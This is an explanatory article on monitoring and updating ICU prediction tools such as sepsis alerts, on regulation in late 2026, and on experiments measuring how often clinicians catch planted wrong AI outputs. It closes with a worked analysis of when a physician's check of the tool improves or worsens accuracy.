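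The example unit sees about 100 septic patients a year, too few to retrain a complex model safely. Feng and colleagues think hospitals and vendors will most likely share the work: the hospital will make local adjustments, and the vendor will make larger changes using data from many sites. A unit that reports the model's errors on its kidney patients may therefore wait months for a retrained model, but it can apply its own correction in the meantime if the contract and the regulator's rules allow.

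Withdrawal is the right choice if the tool does more harm than good even after recalibration, or if a serious fault cannot be fixed quickly. The unit can also withdraw the score for one group of patients and keep it for the rest. Staff need clear notice, because a screen without an alert looks the same whether the patient is at low risk or the tool is off. A physician who has relied on the tool for a year could easily take the missing alert as reassurance.

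### Errors that nobody reports

Clinicians can report only the errors they notice, and they notice false alerts much more readily than missed cases. In the example unit's silent run, the tool gave 135 false alerts and missed 20 septic patients. If staff reported a third of the false alerts but only a tenth of the missed cases, the developer would receive 45 complaints about false alerts and 2 about missed sepsis. The developer would naturally respond by raising the threshold, which would make the tool miss more patients.

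Errors that the physician and the tool both make are the least likely to appear in error reports. If neither suspects an infection, there is no disagreement to record, and when the patient deteriorates the next day, the deterioration may look like a new event.

A random audit of unflagged patients can correct for this. If two intensivists review 20 of the unit's roughly 65 unflagged patients each month, they will read 240 charts in a year and find about six missed cases. Six cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, but they may show what the missed patients had in common. Mixing in some flagged charts helps keep the reviewers blinded to the tool's output.

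### Alerts that prevent the event they predict

A successful alert can look like a false one afterwards. In the silent run, 80 of the 215 alerts were correct. Now that physicians see the alerts, suppose that early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those 80 patients. An audit will find sepsis after only 40 of the 215 alerts, and the PPV will seem to have fallen from 37% to 19%. The tool's sensitivity will also seem to have fallen, from 80% to 67%, because the 20 missed patients still develop sepsis. In fact the tool is as accurate as before, and 40 patients have avoided sepsis.

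Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that staff may lose trust in such a tool even though it is helping their patients. Feng and colleagues add that the more effective a tool is, the faster its performance will appear to decline.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If staff rarely treat flagged patients, treatment can't explain much of a fall in positive predictive value. If they treat most of them, the fall may be a sign that treatment is working, but the model may also have got worse. Comparing treated with untreated patients isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because clinicians tend to treat those who look sickest.

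Updating the model on these outcomes can cause harm. Suppose a group of patients has a 16% risk of sepsis without treatment and an 8% risk with it. The alert threshold is 10%, every alert leads to treatment, and the team refits the model each year on the previous year's outcomes.

| Year | Score | Alert and treatment | Patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | Yes | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | No | 16% |
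| 3 | 16% | Yes | 8% |
| 4 | 8% | No | 16% |

Each update fits the previous year's data perfectly, but every second year the patients lose the treatment that was protecting them. Pooling several years of data would slow this cycle but not remove its cause. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting when predictions change outcomes, cites earlier research showing that naive updating can make models worse in such settings.

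### Retraining on outcomes that the tool has changed

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide which patients with severe lung failure should receive ECMO. Clinicians do not offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Based on the original data, the model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer receive ECMO, and more of them die. When developers retrain the model on the new data, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but nobody will find out because they no longer receive it.

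The figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Good accuracy gives little reassurance here because the deaths match the model's predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) is about this problem. Physicians can create the same loop without software by withholding treatment from patients they expect to die, but a widely used model could spread one such judgement to many hospitals.

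Sepsis tools can have a milder form of this problem, because alerts can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards many definitions of sepsis. If 27 of the example unit's 135 false alerts led to orders that met the definition, those cases would be labelled as sepsis and the PPV would appear to rise from 37% to 50%. Retraining the model on these labels would strengthen the pattern behind the false alerts.

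*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases where a model's training or validation data depend on decisions based on its earlier predictions. The mechanism is well established in theory, but the size of its effect in a working ICU is much less clear. In 2022, Feng and colleagues found very few studies of continuous monitoring and updating of models on medical data, and most of those used simulated data or a single private dataset.

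### Getting data that the tool has not influenced

Blinded review deals with part of the problem. Feng and colleagues describe an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. Diagnosing delirium is partly subjective, so the assessors had to be blinded to the model's predictions. But even blinded assessors cannot know what would have happened to a patient without treatment.

The statistically cleanest way to find out how patients fare without the model is to withhold its scores from a random group of them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs recent data on care without the model. The alternative is to adjust for treatment statistically, but hospitals and clinics often do not record which treatments followed from a prediction.

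Withholding scores is ethically difficult, as the example unit shows. If the unit withheld them from one patient in ten, about 100 patients a year would go without them, 10 of whom would develop sepsis. The tool would have flagged about eight of these, and early treatment might have prevented four cases. The unit could then estimate the tool's sensitivity only to within a range of about 49% to 94%, which is too imprecise to justify the risk to patients in a single ICU. Withholding scores might be more defensible across many hospitals, or for a tool whose benefit is in real doubt.

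Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some units use the model and others do not. These measure whether patients do better, which matters more than whether the predictions look accurate. But they can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

Another option is to build a model that predicts the outcome under a stated treatment. For ECMO, it would estimate a patient's chance of survival with and without the machine, so a low chance without it would no longer count as a reason to withhold it. Ideally, developers would build such a model with data from randomised trials. If they use ordinary records, they have to assume that they have accounted for every important reason why some patients received the treatment and others did not.

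A single unit can at least keep its silent-run data as a reference and record what staff do after each alert. The reference will become outdated, so a new silent run is worthwhile after a major change in treatment.

### Watching for drift after launch

Error reports are a slow way to discover that a tool has deteriorated. Feng and colleagues recommend control charts, which plot a statistic over time and signal when it leaves its normal range. One common type, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, adds up small deviations that would look harmless individually.

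The example unit normally has about four alerts a week. Each week, the chart adds the number of alerts to its running total and subtracts five, which is the expected four plus an allowance of one for ordinary variation. The total never goes below zero. If there are 7, 6, 8 and 7 alerts in four successive weeks, the total rises from zero to 2, 3, 6 and 8. With a limit of 7, the chart signals in the fourth week. A lower limit would catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms, which is the same trade-off the unit faces with the tool itself.

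Feng and colleagues tested this approach in a simulation of a tool that forecasts blood pressure. They charted the tool's two inputs (baseline pressure and heart rate) and its prediction errors. After 30 patients, they slightly changed the average baseline pressure and made a larger change to the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The charts signalled five patients later. The researchers had set each chart's false alarm rate at 5%, so three independent charts would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Real changes may be more gradual and so take longer to detect.

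Charts of the inputs can reveal a problem before outcomes are known. For instance, a sudden rise in missing lactate values may appear within a day. When the outcome takes a long time, the team can track an earlier one, such as survival to 5 days instead of 30. The team can also learn of some changes without charts. Feng and colleagues advise the monitoring team to join the hospital's mailing lists, so that it hears about a new treatment guideline before it affects the scores.

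Tracking the AUROC alone can miss serious drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model, built on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, over the next six years. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 on the original data to an average of 0.875 afterwards, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Some increase was inevitable because the developers had fitted the model to the original data, but most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

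Retraining the model every six months raised the average AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave 0.892, so updating more often brought no improvement. This is useful evidence about how often to update, but it comes from a simulation in which no clinician acted on the predictions, so it leaves out the feedback loops that would occur with a live tool.

Monitoring also needs someone with the authority to act. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* stresses that someone must interpret the results, take responsibility for a response and record it, because a chart does not correct a model. The unit should decide before launch who may suspend the tool at weekends.

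### US and EU rules in late 2026

In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance permission to change an AI device. The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without submitting a new application for each. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects.

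Healthcare Dive explains that changes must stay within the device's intended use. If a vendor's plan included recalibration for particular patient groups, the vendor could correct the kidney patients' scores under that plan. Extending an adult sepsis tool to children would probably need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and manufacturers' quality systems.

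The guidance contains recommendations for manufacturers and does not require hospitals to monitor their tools. A hospital should ask whether the vendor has such a plan, what it allows, and how staff will learn that the version has changed. It should not assume that the plan covers recalibration done by the hospital itself.

Some of the US framework is unfinished. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use in January 2025 and plans to finalise it in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It also plans to draft guidance on generative AI and published a discussion paper on the subject in August (FDA, 2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create specific rules for models that academic hospitals build for themselves, according to RAPS's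 *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

The European Union's AI Act requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions, assign competent and trained people to oversee the systems, monitor how they work, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If hospitals have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents.

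These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. It also lets the European Commission relax particular requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

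The Act's training duty already applies, but the July amendment weakened it. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff who use AI had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, which leaves a hospital to decide what its intensivists should learn.

A device already on the market when the 2028 rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a major retraining might bring it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and a public hospital should ask its lawyers whether this deadline applies to its systems.

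## How often physicians catch a wrong output

Recalibration and error reports take weeks or months to have any effect. Until then, the physician at the bedside has to catch each wrong output. Researchers cannot count unnoticed errors in a working unit, so they plant wrong outputs in simulated or written cases. Their results vary widely. In one experiment, ICU physicians stopped more than four in five dangerous recommendations. In another, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than one in five mammograms when the software suggested a wrong rating.

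### The Imperial College simulation

The experiment closest to intensive care took place in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 ICU physicians to each assess six simulated patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the physician could revise their own. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

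The researchers invented the tool and wrote its recommendations themselves, making the unsafe ones extreme. One was a very large increase in vasopressors for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers told the physicians that the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for totals of 152 and 76. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (margin of error 75% to 91%), which is their detection rate, and 29% of the safe ones, which is their false rejection rate.

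The second figure is harder to interpret. Nobody knows the best dose of fluid or noradrenaline for a particular patient with sepsis, and the doses the physicians first chose for the same patient varied widely. Some of those who stopped a safe recommendation may have preferred another dose, although the researchers had explained that stopping a recommendation meant more than disagreeing with it.

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 92%. This includes physicians who accepted the unsafe recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, on the reasonable assumption that the senior would have stopped it. But physicians often asked for help whatever the AI recommended: in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, 36% after a safe one and 57% after an unsafe one. They accepted about 13 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with about 7 of these. At the 40% rate, they would have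 asked for help with about 5 anyway. The lower rate of 83%, which excludes these requests for help, is therefore a better measure of how often physicians recognised the danger themselves.

Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped unsafe recommendations about as often as senior physicians (79% and 83%), but they asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians.

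In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had just rejected. Two people are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens, but a colleague who trusts the tool could apply similar pressure on a real unit.

Unsafe advice could also influence physicians' prescriptions. They changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation and 0.01 after a safe one. For comparison, among the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data, a first dose typically differed from the group's average by 0.04. The physicians who moved furthest towards the unsafe dose tended to be those who asked for help.

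### Where the physicians looked

Those 19 physicians wore glasses that recorded where they were looking. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports their fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when the advice was safe. They did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

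Festor and colleagues take this to mean that physicians made no visible attempt to find out why the advice was wrong. The physicians may simply not have needed to reread the chart, because they had just spent several minutes with it and a huge dose of noradrenaline is obviously wrong for a patient with high blood pressure. Either way, they seem to have caught the errors by recognising an implausible dose. If the tool had calculated a plausible dose from a wrong weight or an old lactate, a physician could find the error only by going back to the source data.

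The screen also showed four explanations of each recommendation: how much better the tool rated it than the alternatives, its predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential past patients. Physicians fixated on each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. With only 19 physicians, that difference could be due to chance.

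Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A hospital that asks staff whether a tool's explanations are helpful will therefore learn little about whether staff use them.

### Two experiments from 2023

Earlier experiments were less reassuring. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) had 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assess written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians used the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

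The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. In six others they saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, about four times as much. With the biased model, clinicians got about 15% of the judgements they would otherwise have made correctly wrong.

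Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on. The biased models' heatmaps could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density, which should have warned the clinician. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the other experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides follow-up. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

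| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how the same radiologists would have done without one. The figures in the last column are not exact detection rates, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category was counted as wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as grounds for a hypothesis, not proof of an effect.

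### Physicians who had the outcomes in front of them

A physician who misses one error might still learn from experience that a tool is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

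The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The 105 physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they then rated its effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer for both groups was 50.

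The treatment decisions help to explain why physicians did not notice the error from the outcomes. At those rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others. The label would seem right only because the physician had acted on it. To discover the error, the physician would have to compare the treated patients in the two groups, about 70% of whom recovered in each group.

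In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The other 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but they rated the drug at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest. A typical physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had few to compare with the treated ones.

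The task was very artificial. The physicians, who had reported their own profession on a survey platform, knew nothing about the patients except the label, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had tested the AI. No comparison group received labels from another source. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public with a classification that they did not describe as coming from AI, so people may defer to labels in general. That would be about as worrying in an ICU, where the evidence is much messier and outcomes are rarely known immediately. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability explained who followed the labels.

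### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

An LLM can give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used photographs of skin conditions to test whether such reasons mislead people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The 623 members of the public had to tell a harmless mole from a melanoma. An LLM's explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Both effects were larger than with heatmaps, similar images or no explanation.

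The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each of 12 photographs. Wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that clinical knowledge protected the physicians. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

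The physicians may have been good at spotting the AI's errors, but the numbers are weaker evidence of this than they look. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong suggestions had few correct diagnoses to overturn. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would count as unharmed. About four in five of the AI's suggestions were right, but with its help the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only about a third of cases. They may have been cautious about everything the AI suggested, whether right or wrong.

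Xu and colleagues also classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. The deferential share was about seven percentage points higher among 320 medical students than among the physicians. This measure has a similar weakness, because each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 69% to 78% chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being classed as deferential.

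Half the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. With LLM explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. But the study divided its physicians among eight groups of about 19, so the difference is roughly four people. Final accuracy across all cases did not depend on the order, although Xu and colleagues report that seeing the AI's diagnosis first led to worse results when the AI was wrong.

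One benefit of LLM explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. The explanations came from GPT-4V, which is now an old model, and newer models may produce more persuasive explanations.

### Misleading explanations and medical students

People who cannot check an explanation are much worse off. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 25 examination questions to 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but had not begun their main hospital placements. One group received no explanations, one received correct explanations written by AI, and one received plausible but misleading ones.

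Solan (2026) reports in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* that students given no explanation answered 21% of the questions correctly, those given correct explanations 23%, and those given misleading ones 9%. On a scale from 1 to 3, average confidence was 1.42 without explanations and about 1.9 with either kind. Students given misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

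In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted. The students therefore chose that option in about 64% of all their answers, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. More students followed the explanations that were more persuasive.

Oddly, students followed misleading explanations most of the time, but correct ones hardly helped them. Perhaps the misleading explanations supported one option more directly, even though the researchers had matched the two kinds for length and format. Until somebody repeats the trial, it is easier to believe that misleading explanations do harm than that correct ones have no benefit.

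The questions were also far too hard for these students. If each had five options, guessing alone would have given 20%. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the students worked unsupervised in an artificial test, unlike students who use AI on the wards with senior clinicians. The trial is a reasonable guide to what happens when people ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar disease and have no one to consult, but not to how an intensivist would judge advice about septic shock.

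### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | What could reveal the error | Result when the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 | The dose itself | 83% stopped |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 from biased models | History, tests and X-ray | Accuracy down 11 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 | The mammogram | 20% to 46% correct |
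| Vinas and colleagues | Labels carried no information | Comparing outcomes across patients | Most followed the labels |
| Xu and colleagues (physicians) | About 1 in 5 | The photograph | Little change from a very low level |
| Teng and colleagues | All, in one group | Medical knowledge | 9% correct, against 21% without AI |

The size of the error probably matters most. The Imperial physicians did well at spotting doses that the researchers had chosen to be extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the detection rate. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be much harder to tell apart. None of these experiments varied only the size of the error, so they don't show how quickly detection falls as errors become subtler.

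Even a large error can be hard to verify. The drug in the second experiment by Vinas and colleagues was completely useless, but physicians could discover this only by keeping count over dozens of patients. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to an AI when its output was harder to confirm independently.

Seniority seemed to help in mammography but made little difference to how often the Imperial physicians stopped unsafe advice. Experience probably protects physicians when it gives them their own answer to the question at hand, which many years in medicine do not guarantee. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* also warns against treating experience as a sufficient safeguard. In that study, AI greatly improved emergency specialists' performance on subtle cases, so they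 must have been missing a good deal without it. General training in AI may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians with this training still followed wrong advice.

The Imperial physicians had to commit to a dose before they saw the AI's, while those in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw the label first. Seeing the output first can lead to what Réa-Neto and Vieira call "algorithmic anchoring", in which the first output shapes all the reasoning that follows. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders, and their results also suggest this effect, but their numbers are small.

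Physicians' beliefs about a tool may also affect how often they catch its errors. The physicians at Imperial knew that nobody had tested their tool prospectively, whereas the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 university students who classified imaginary tissue samples, reports that students adopted less of the AI's bias when they were warned.

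The share of planted errors explains little of the difference between these experiments. It was about a third at Imperial and almost the same in the main set of mammograms, but the results differed widely. The share matters more when applying the results to practice. A participant who has already seen one absurd recommendation will be looking for another, while someone who has read 200 accurate summaries in a row has much less reason to look and probably catches fewer errors.

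### What carries over to a working ICU

The Imperial result is the best available estimate of how often physicians catch one kind of error, a grossly wrong dose that they have time to consider. Suppose a unit receives 200 dose recommendations a week, 1% of them grossly unsafe. At a detection rate of 83%, physicians would miss about one unsafe recommendation every three weeks. At the simulation's false rejection rate, they would also reject about 57 safe ones a week, and how much that matters depends on how good the tool is.

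Physicians might catch more or fewer wrong outputs in a real unit than in the simulation. The simulation had no time pressure, and physicians took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists time pressure among the factors that can make clinicians more likely to accept wrong suggestions. But intensivists can examine a real patient repeatedly, send another blood sample and discuss the case with several colleagues. The nurse who adjusts the infusion may also question an absurd dose, whereas the nurse in the simulation argued for it.

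The same review describes an ICU interview study, which suggests that clinicians may become less able to detect errors as a system takes over more of the work. The Imperial physicians had each worked out their own dose. But a physician supervising a closed-loop ventilator may have no setting in mind to compare with the machine's, so 83% is probably too optimistic for that job.

Physicians' willingness to ask for help should carry over better, since junior physicians already ask for help at work. Asking protects patients only if a senior physician is available and looks at the patient before looking at the tool's output. If the junior physician begins the phone call with the AI's recommendation, it anchors the senior physician's judgement too.

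The findings on explanations are consistent enough to act on. Heatmaps did not protect clinicians from wrong outputs in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, and the Imperial physicians showed no clear increase in attention to explanations when the advice was dangerous. LLM explanations improved primary care physicians' diagnoses less than the prediction alone did, although that difference could be due to chance. A unit should not count an explanation as a safety measure unless it has tested whether staff catch more errors with it.

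A unit also should not assume that its physicians will learn from experience which patients a tool misjudges. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues are too artificial to show how often physicians fail to learn this in practice, but the mechanism is the same as in the ECMO example, where acting on the predictions hid their errors. Counting results across patients, as in the silent run and the audits of unflagged patients, finds such errors more reliably.

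The first step of the bedside routine, recording an impression before looking at the output, is worth adopting even with limited evidence, because it takes a few seconds and probably does little harm. It may matter most for LLMs, which tired physicians often consult first about a confusing patient.

Almost all of these experiments showed people a wrong statement and recorded whether they accepted it. In intensive care, the more dangerous error may be an alert that never appears or a drug reaction missing from a summary. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' accuracy fell when the AI had missed a cancer, so a tool that fails to flag a problem can mislead experts. None of the experiments above measured how often intensivists notice a missing sepsis alert. The rate could be well below 83%, because there is no implausible number on the screen to alert them to the error.

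## When a physician's check helps and when it does harm

The physicians in the Imperial simulation stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations but also 29% of the safe ones. Stopping safe recommendations hardly matters when a tool is often wrong, but when it is nearly always right, most of the outputs that physicians reject are correct, and replacing them can do more harm than catching the few wrong ones prevents.

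### The dispute over human review

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US physicians, published a policy on AI. It makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm, according to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026). The policy accepts that physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still requires them to interpret the output and justify what they do. Most physicians seem to want this authority. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% said that physicians should have the final say over AI-assisted recommendations.

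In their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla challenge the thinking behind such rules. They argue that generative AI already equals or beats licensed physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, they expect it to be better than the two together as well, so asking humans to correct its errors would probably make care worse.

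*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports two reasons why a physician's check may do harm. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is that physicians may lose skills they no longer practise. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says that the better the AI becomes, the more likely a physician's correction is to be a mistake.

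Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, as they acknowledge, and some of the comparisons are skewed in the AI's favour. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians, but the physicians reviewed only 302 of those cases. A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the four also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

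Some replies address the argument more directly than others. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says there is more to practising medicine than performing a diagnostic test. That is true, but it doesn't answer a claim about accuracy. The oncologist Vinay Prasad sees little value in publishing such predictions, but he accepts that physicians could worsen outcomes by overriding AI.

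In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that better scores on individual tasks need not mean better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect the rate of treatment failure. The trial tested decision support, so it does not show what AI would achieve alone, but it is still a good reason to ask for evidence on patient outcomes before removing anyone from the process.

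A reader commenting on Prasad's post points out that in studies where a model beats physicians, a human expert has usually assembled and checked the case beforehand. This matters most for intensive care because an ICU record has not been prepared in this way. A model reading the record of the woman in Osijek would have received the false magnesium result, which staff found to be wrong by looking at the patient and taking another sample. A physician answering a written case can do neither, so these studies leave out much of what a bedside check can add.

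### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a tool's output is correct with probability a. The physician rejects wrong outputs at the detection rate d and correct ones at the false rejection rate f. After a rejection, the physician follows their own plan, which is right with probability q. The check then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)dq − af(1 − q)

The first term is the share of the tool's outputs that were wrong and that the physician replaced with something right. The second is the share that were right and that the physician replaced with something wrong.

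The results below are for 1,000 outputs, using the Imperial rates (d = 0.83 and f = 0.29) and assuming that q is 0.8.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors added | Accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 133 | 46 | 88.6% |
| 90% | 66 | 52 | 91.4% |
| 97% | 20 | 56 | 93.4% |
| 99% | 7 | 57 | 93.9% |

The check adds about 1.4 percentage points at an accuracy of 90% and costs about 3.6 points at 97%. The break-even point is near 92%, and writing it as odds makes it easier to understand:

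a / (1 − a) = (d / f) × q / (1 − q)

The ratio d/f, here 2.9, is the likelihood ratio of a rejection. The physician's own odds of being right are 4 to 1, so the check breaks even when the tool's odds of being right are about 11.4 to 1, which is an accuracy of 92%.

A physician can therefore improve the results of a tool that is more accurate than they are. In the example, the physician's plan is right 80% of the time and the tool is right 90% of the time, but the check helps because the physician rejects wrong outputs more often than correct ones. If physicians rejected both equally often, d/f would be 1, and the check would help only when the tool was less accurate than the physician's own plan. The claim in the *JAMA* essay is most plausible where physicians' rejections depend little on whether the tool is wrong.

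### What the formula leaves out

The two rates come from a simulation with extreme errors, and subtle errors are harder to catch. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. At that detection rate, checking a tool that is 90% accurate would be worth it only if physicians rejected fewer than about 7% of its correct outputs.

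The false rejection rate of 29%, however, may be too high, because some of those rejections may only have replaced one safe dose with another. If the true rate were 10%, the break-even point would rise from 92% to about 97%.

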